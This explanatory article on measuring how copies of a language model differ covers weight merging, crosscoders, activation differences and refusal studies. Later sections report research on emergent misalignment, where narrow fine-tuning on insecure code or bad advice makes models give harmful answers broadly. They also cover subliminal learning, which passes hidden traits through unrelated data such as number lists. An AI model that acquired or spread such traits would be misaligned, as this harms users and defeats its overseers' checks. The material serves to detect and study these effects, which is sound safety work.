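The two-basin result from BERT, a small and old model, only partly held for RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining. Juneja and colleagues found that the barriers between RoBERTa copies were similar in size to those between BERT copies, but the RoBERTa copies formed no clear groups and did much better on HANS. Longer pretraining may remove the split, but Kwok and colleagues found with OLMo that it doesn't reliably lower the barriers.

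The choice of loss matters even more with generative models. Suppose two copies each give the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the model made by averaging their weights gives it 0.6 and the next-best answer 0.3. The log loss rises by 0.41, but greedy decoding still picks the right answer, so there is no barrier if the loss is the error rate. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast when perturbing a model's weights. A basin appeared when success was measured on whole tasks, but not with the smoother likelihood. Within the basin, the model often phrased its reasoning differently but still reached the right answer. The basin tended to be wider for easier tests.

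A low barrier does not prove that two models share a base, either. For separately trained models, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports low barriers for Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters and a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B. The paper suggests that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all contribute to the difference.

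### Averaging copies in one basin

Developers care about barriers mainly because a low one suggests that they can average the copies' weights into a merged model, which costs no more to run than a single copy. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested this on three Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they trained separate adapters on mathematics, code, instruction following, several languages and safety. They saved each adapter at eight points, ranging from a quarter to five times the training length that gave it the lowest validation loss.

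The average loss barrier between two adapters grew with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate and conclude that the adapters never left the base model's basin. If the loss is measured in nats per token, as is usual, a rise of 0.35 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%, so I would not call it negligible.

Simple averaging nevertheless got much worse. By the longest training time, the merged models had lost an average of 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy across four of the domains, and up to 45 points on a single domain. TIES, another merging method, discards the smallest changes in each adapter and resolves conflicts where adapters change a weight in opposite directions. TIES worked best with adapters trained well past their individual optimum.

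The safety results show how much behaviour can vary among merges of the same adapters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the merged 4-billion-parameter model refused. Task arithmetic, the third method, rescales the adapters' updates before combining them.

| Training length, relative to each adapter's optimum | Simple averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
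| 1 | 25.5 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |

In the last row, all three models come from the same five adapters, but one refuses 6% of the requests and another 64%. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the overtrained adapters, which TIES filters out and averaging doesn't. Dilution probably contributes too, because an average of five adapters contains only a fifth of the safety adapter's update. Task arithmetic kept most of the refusals even though it doesn't filter anything.

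Pairwise barriers could not have predicted this. The average of five adapters doesn't lie on the line between any two of them, and Juneja and colleagues point out that low loss on every line between pairs doesn't guarantee low loss in the space between those lines. The barrier also doesn't reflect changes in refusals unless the loss includes refusals.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

Barriers and stitching can show that two models differ, but not which concept the difference involves. To identify the concept, researchers train a dictionary, which is a large set of directions called latents. They can rebuild any activation by adding up a few latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept that a person can recognise from the texts that activate it.

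A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a dictionary for two models at once. For a text x, it computes one set of strengths fⱼ(x), most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild both models' activations:

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat + b_chat

Each latent j therefore has one strength but two directions, dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat. If fine-tuning created the concept, the base model has no use for it, and dⱼ,base should shrink to zero. The usual score compares the lengths of the two directions:

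Δⱼ = ½(1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖))

The score is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, 0.75 when the base direction is half as long as the chat direction, and 1 when the base direction is zero. Researchers count latents that score above 0.9 as chat-only. The method also works for two copies of one base, with one copy in place of the base model.

### Features that only look new

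However, a latent can score 1 even if the concept exists in both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues traced this to the penalty that keeps most strengths at zero (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). In the original crosscoder, this penalty adds fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖) to the training loss for each latent.

This penalty can delete a weak feature, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength a in one model and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength u. Training sets u to minimise (a − u)² + μu, where μ is the size of the penalty, which gives u = a − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.8, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.6, and the same concept at strength 0.3 in the base model disappears. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although fine-tuning only made the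 concept stronger.

The penalty can also split one shared concept into two latents, one for each model. Since both respond to the same texts, their combined penalty is f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖, the same as for a single shared latent, so the loss does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, and found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

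A test for shrinkage and decoupling measures how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat direction that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. The same calculation reveals shrinkage when applied to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling when applied to the part it did rebuild.

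Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at a middle layer. The original type of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed these checks. The team then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. This discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because they would take up two places instead of one. The new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the checks far more often, and many represented a clear concept, such as false information, personal questions or particular reasons to refuse.

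Anyone comparing two copies this way should run the same checks before calling a feature exclusive to one of them. The evidence comes from one pair of models at one layer. Because a dictionary is itself trained, retraining it with a new seed would also show which latents are stable.

A simpler alternative is to train the dictionary on the difference between two models' activations for the same text. Whatever the models share cancels out, so every latent describes a change, and the dictionary doesn't use most of its capacity on concepts that fine-tuning left alone. But the difference doesn't include the starting value. If a concept goes from 0 to 0.2 in one case and from 1 to 1.2 in another, the dictionary receives 0.2 both times, so it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that became stronger.

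### Reading the average difference

A dictionary is sometimes unnecessary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards and averaged the differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They used only the first five tokens of each sample and one middle layer. The average vector at each position shows how fine-tuning shifted the activations regardless of the text's topic, and CKA does not measure this shift.

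The team interpreted the vectors in two main ways. They inserted a scaled vector into the model while it processed a prompt designed to make it repeat words, and recorded which words it predicted. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, a technique called steering. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When its vector was inserted, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it changed a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat-loving coffee.

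The study covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven others, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers often use fine-tuned models like these as test cases with a known peculiarity.

| What fine-tuning taught | Number of models |
|---|---|
| False facts, through synthetic documents | 20 |
| Bad medical, financial or sporting advice | 6 |
| A word game in which the model hides a word | 6 |
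| A love of cats, through lists of numbers | 1 |

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. To test whether this was enough to identify the training, the team gave the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the model had learned. Rival agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 roughly meant that the agent had found the general subject, and a score of 4 or more meant that it knew important details.

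| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the average differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large contrast, and other graders and another agent gave similar results. The task does favour the method, since each model had learned one unusual thing and the agent had access to the model from just before that training. But the team could still read the traces when it compared some of the fine-tuned models with the original base model, even though that comparison also included the much larger changes from chat training.

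### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace

The team attributes this to overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" on every input, because the data has no examples that would penalize it for doing so.

To test this, they removed the shift. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. On the fine-tuning data, the loss rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, as it should if the shift is overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but replacing control directions raised it about as much, so that result is inconclusive.

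If uniform data cause the shift, more varied data should reduce it. The team added unrelated web text to 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Adding one document for every ten weakened the traces a great deal, and with equal amounts the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other two models. So the readable shift is largely a side effect of narrow data, and a copy can learn much the same thing without that shift.

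Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broad field, such as a branch of science, had clearer traces than chat models but fainter ones than narrowly fine-tuned models. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but the absence of one doesn't rule out training that changed the copy's behaviour in many small ways.

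## Does any of these distances predict behaviour?

A distance predicts behaviour if copies behave less alike the further apart they are by that measure. Testing this requires many models with known histories, all answering the same prompts. Chang and colleagues built such a collection of 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters, and compared which harmful requests each refused.

### 150 models and 3,212 requests

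Chang and colleagues took 75 base models from an earlier project, DataDecide, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. DataDecide had pretrained three models, differing only in their seed, on each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source of text together with rules for filtering and mixing it.

Each model then gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to avoid refusal, and another language model, WildGuard, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the average correlation between two models' per-prompt refusal rates, corrected for sampling noise.

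| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 |
| A data recipe, but not a pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The correlation drops by 0.173 when two models share a recipe but not a pretraining run, and by only another 0.032 when they share neither. For all 25 recipes, it was highest for pairs that shared both and lowest for pairs that shared neither. On the one recipe that the team tested further, the first drop was slightly larger in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and about the same size with different safety data.

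Even models that share neither correlate at 0.779, partly because some requests are easy or hard for almost any model to refuse. To remove this general agreement, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 wordings, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each wording. The gap in correlation between pairs with and without a shared run then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so copies of one base also agree on which combinations they refuse.

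The recipe for the pretraining text accounted for 49% of the variance in average refusal rates, compared with 32% for the base model within a recipe and 19% for the order of the fine-tuning examples. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

### Repeating a pretraining run

The high correlation within a base could come from the shared seed or from the trained weights themselves. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Copies of different runs among these three correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, copies of runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and copies of a single run at 0.985, so the seed explains little of the agreement. Copies of runs that shared either only the initial weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822,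 compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

Refusal profiles matched every copy to the other copy from its pretraining run, but they were much worse at identifying the data recipe. When a copy's base model was new to the method, the method identified the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with an average of two for guessing.

The 0.984 figure applies only to copies that differ in the order of their fine-tuning examples. The base models all come from one family and have at most 1 billion parameters.

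The judge, WildGuard, is another weakness. It classified 52.8% of replies as non-refusals, but a comparison with human labels put the true figure at about 27.8%. Two of the authors therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves. Before correction for noise, the correlation was higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The 95% interval for the human-label difference is 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

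### Weight distance beside refusals

Chang and colleagues also measured weight distances between some of the copies. The table gives the results for the twelve copies they trained again with the work divided differently among the chips, and for copies trained on a new order of examples.

| What changed in fine-tuning | Average weight distance | Correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the work among chips | 8.97 | 0.9999 |
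| Order of the examples | 34.34 | 0.984 |

In this table, the greater distance goes with the greater difference in behaviour. But the table effectively provides only two data points, because the distances within each row either hardly vary or show no pattern. Among the twelve repeats, every correlation was indistinguishable from 1, regardless of distance.

To check their methods, Chang and colleagues reproduced the safety training of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2. That training consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

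| Two versions of OLMo 2 1B | Weight distance | Correlation of refusal rates | Largest difference in refusal rate on any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO repeated with the same seed | 1.67 | 0.997 | 1.6 points |
| DPO with a new order of examples | about 3.05 | 0.981 to 0.989 | 7.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning by the team and by Ai2 | 15.6 | 0.997 | 0.8 points |

A distance of about 3 in OLMo 2 went with roughly as much change in refusals as a distance of 34 in the DataDecide models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the base models differ and the same distance may affect behaviour more in one than in the other.

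The last two rows avoid that problem because all their models descend from one base. The pair 15.6 apart in weight distance behaved more alike than the pairs about 3 apart, the opposite of what weight distance would predict. However, the rows compare different stages of training, and even a short DPO step may move the weights in a direction that affects refusals.

A small enough change to the weights has a small effect on any given output probability, because the probabilities vary continuously with the weights. But it is hard to know how small is small enough, because the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

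### Activations that track refusals

Activations might predict refusals better when measured along a direction connected with refusing. Chang and colleagues calculated such a direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Across twelve models, the average cosine between two models' directions was 0.947 if they shared a base and −0.021 if they didn't.

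The team then took pairs of models from different pretraining runs and recorded where each prompt's activations fell along each model's own direction. They tested whether the model with the higher value on a prompt also refused that prompt more often. At a layer and position chosen in advance, the difference in values correlated with the difference in refusal rates at 0.306. At the last token of layer 13, which an earlier exploration of other models had suggested, the correlation was 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the refusal differences.

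The layers and positions that best identified a shared base were poor predictors of refusals. In the initial set of twelve models, distances at the eight combinations of layer and position that separated the bases most clearly had a correlation of at most 0.08 with differences in refusals. A layer chosen because it identifies a model's origin may therefore be a poor choice for predicting its behaviour. The analysis compared models from different runs, so it does not show how well differences between two copies of one base would predict their refusals.

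### Narrow training with broad effects

A small, specialised change to a model can affect a wide range of its behaviour. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also caused a broad range of concerning behaviour unrelated to code.

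The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

An adapter of rank 1 can be enough to cause the effect. In such an adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so on an input x it adds

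BAx = b(a · x)

The adapter always adds the same vector b, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that an adapter this simple can produce broad misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

A low-rank update can still move the weights a long way. Rao and colleagues gave the adapter a scaling factor of 256, which moves the weights 256 times as far as a factor of 1 would and leaves the rank at 1. So the experiment shows that an update with very few parameters can change behaviour broadly, but it is weaker evidence about what a short update can do.

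### Does the effect return with a new seed?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds for each model. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

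| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three showed it with only one, and the rest never showed it. Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds may come from the significance test. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger difference with its first seed than Qwen3-235B had with either, but only Qwen's results were significant.

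Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect with both seeds only in models above 200 billion parameters. Rao and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training on financial advice, so size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

The timing also matters when predicting misalignment from how much a copy has changed. In the seven runs with a significant effect, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which Schreiber and Goldstein detected no misalignment. A copy can thus learn most of the task with little effect on its other behaviour, then change broadly while its task score barely changes. Some misalignment may have been present earlier but too weak for the test to detect.

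Misalignment can also be a minor part of the total change. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that it made up about 3% of the shift in behaviour during this kind of training. Changes in style and persona came first. An overall measure such as average KL would therefore mostly reflect those other changes.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misaligned answers could have very different mixes of the eight behaviours.

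### Do misaligned copies move in the same direction?

If different kinds of harmful training pushed a base model in one common direction, an investigator could look for that direction and ignore the total distance. Rao and colleagues describe supporting evidence from Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that models fine-tuned on different data developed similar internal directions for misalignment.

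*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the behaviour of three copies trained on medical, financial and sporting data, which gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. It also measures how far fine-tuning shifted each copy's preference towards the misaligned answer in fixed pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer. On ten validation pairs, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. The other two copies shifted just as far as the medical copy, even though all the misaligned answers came from the medical copy. With only ten pairs, the close match may be partly luck, and similar preferences could still arise from different internal changes.

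Directions in weight space may be useful too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which Fierro and Roger detected emergent misalignment during training from the cosine between a model's weight update and a known misalignment direction. The method required no behavioural tests, but the evidence is limited to models with 7 billion parameters.

Rao and colleagues found that the path an adapter takes during training is a less reliable signal. Let vₜ be the adapter's weights at step t. They calculated the cosine between vₜ₊₅ − vₜ and vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, which is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and 1 if they turn straight back. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training. Rao and colleagues also saw a sudden turn around step 200 when they first trained on bad advice, but not when they went on to train on good advice and then bad advice again. Across their experiments,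 these turns did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

An experiment of this kind can easily mislead. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and more bad advice failed to bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

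In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the activations that the evaluation prompts had produced before it. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in overlapping directions on the training and evaluation prompts. This suggests that the base model helps determine where the effects of narrow training will spread, which cannot be predicted from the length of the update.

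### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one copy to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. A teacher model with some preference writes text that doesn't mention it, such as lists of numbers, and a student model trained on that text acquires the preference. One example is the model in Minder and colleagues' study that acquired a preference for cats after training on numbers. The trait passes when the teacher and student share a base model, but mostly doesn't otherwise.

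A one-step argument explains why a shared start matters. Suppose both models begin at θ₀ and the teacher has already made a small update Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the training prompts with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own update is

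Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T

and the product of the two updates is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖²

A square cannot be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves against the teacher's update, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For example, a model might have two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its output on number prompts is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises u to 0.1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 0.1. The student is then trained to match that output, with a step size of 0.5. Both of its weights affect the output equally, so each rises by 0.05. The student now has a slight preference for cats, although it was trained only on numbers.

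Suppose a student from another base also computes its number output as u + v, but its love of cats is u − v. The same training raises both weights by 0.05, so u − v stays at 0. The two students gave the same outputs before training and received the same data, but the second didn't acquire the trait because its love of cats depends on the weights in a different way.

The argument guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which is zero if the teacher's update doesn't change its outputs on the training prompts. The argument also covers only one small step in which the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, whereas real students take many steps and usually train on sampled text. Still, it explains why sharing a base model can matter more than the visible content of the data. A developer who removes every mention of a trait from a teacher's text may still pass the trait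 on to another copy of the same base.

### Biases that come with the base

The base also influences which habits a copy has after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. They asked each question in a neutral form and in a form designed to trigger the bias, then scored the normalised difference between the answers from −1 to 1.

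Itzhak and colleagues chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose published fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of logic, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. They then trained each base on both models' instruction data, using three seeds for each combination. Models with the same base had more similar bias patterns than models trained on the same data, the opposite of what we would expect if the data caused the biases. Changing the seed had a smaller effect.

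OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, made by other developers, gave a similar result. The 150-model study is a stronger test of the general idea because many of its base models have the same architecture and data and differ only in the training run.

### The representation lottery

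Base models that seem equally good can still give different results after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to learn the geography indirectly. The runs differed only in seed, and their final losses were within 5% of each other.

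Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The training examples used cities either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, while median accuracy on new examples like those in training was 89%.

The pretraining run mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, only those near the threshold for generalising varied much from seed to seed. For most bases, the copies would therefore all succeed or all fail, but copies of a borderline base could differ, much as the 100 copies of BERT did on unusual sentences.

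Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better. Across the 278 models, the total change in weights correlated at −0.40 with accuracy on the mixed test, which accounts for only 16% of the variance. Yang and Park suggest that models with a poor map of the cities have to reshape it to fit the training examples, and that the reshaped map doesn't extend to mixed groups.

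They tested this explanation by changing the representations directly. In a separate version of the experiment, giving the model the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy on the mixed test from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained the activations of two poor models to match those of a good one, which raised the poor models' accuracy to 28% and 27%.

Training the poor models to match the good model's outputs did not improve their accuracy on the mixed test, which stayed at about 7%, even though KL fell from 0.06 to 0.03 in one and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other. Evidently, two models can become more alike in their ordinary predictions but not in what they can learn next. The result also fits the subliminal-learning argument, since the teacher and student came from different pretraining runs.

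Transferring activations also worked in a language model, Pythia-160M, which had to combine two separately learned facts about invented people and places. Matching a better model's activations in a late layer raised accuracy from 22.2% to 40.3%, while a control that matched the model's own earlier activations reached 25.6%. Matching activations in early layers did not help. Yang and Park showed that representations matter, but they did not find a property of them that reliably identifies good base models before fine-tuning.

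### What an investigator can infer from a distance

Weight distance is strongest as evidence of ancestry, and Chang and colleagues relied on it when their first attempt to reproduce OLMo 2 failed. They had started from the weights named in the model's documentation. After supervised fine-tuning, the distance between their model and Ai2's was 4,955, although two of their own runs with different seeds were only 42.6 apart. Ai2 had evidently started from another checkpoint, which the team found in a different branch of the same repository. When they started from that checkpoint, the distance fell to 15.6.

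Distance is a much weaker guide to average behaviour, as the failed attempt also shows. The finished models came from different starting weights, but their refusal rates were within 3 percentage points of each other on all seven sources of prompts. Changing the order of the DPO examples moved the weights by a distance of only about 3, but changed one refusal rate by 7.6 points. An investigator can reasonably expect two copies to have similar averages if their distance is typical of repeats of the same recipe and earlier repeats behaved alike. The same distance would not justify that expectation if someone had trained one copy on different data.

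Neither a short distance nor a high correlation guarantees similar behaviour on any one prompt. In the 150-model study, when one copy failed to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time, the other copy from the same base reached that threshold in only 75% of cases. Some of that gap is sampling noise, because a prompt with a true non-refusal rate of exactly 90% would reach the threshold in about two-thirds of samples of 20.

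Averages are least informative about rare inputs. Suppose one copy gives a safe answer with probability 0.99 on every prompt, and another does the same except on one prompt in 10,000, where the probability is 0.01. The KL divergence on that prompt is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.00045. A random test of 3,212 prompts would have about a 27% chance of including at least one such prompt.
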